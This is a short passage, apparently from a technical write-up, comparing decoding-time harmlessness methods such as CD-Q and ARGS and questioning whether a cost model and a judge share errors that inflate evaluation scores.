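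That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same judge rated answers as steadily more harmless as λ rose under CD-Q, a method that guides the language model token by token. The cost model used for evaluation also isn't fully independent of the one that chose the answers, because both were trained on the same family of human-labeled data. If both models underrate the same kinds of harmful answers, choosing answers with one will also improve the other's scores. The correlations can't distinguish this shared error from a judge that merges two qualities, but human ratings of answers to the same prompts at each value of λ could.

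CD-Q's results also show why the difference between a cost model and a critic matters. A method that guides each token has to evaluate unfinished answers. ARGS, an older method of this kind, evaluates them with a model trained on finished answers, and it did poorly. CD-Q instead trains a network to predict how the finished answer will score, as a critic does, and GPT-4o-mini rated it the best of the token-by-token methods.
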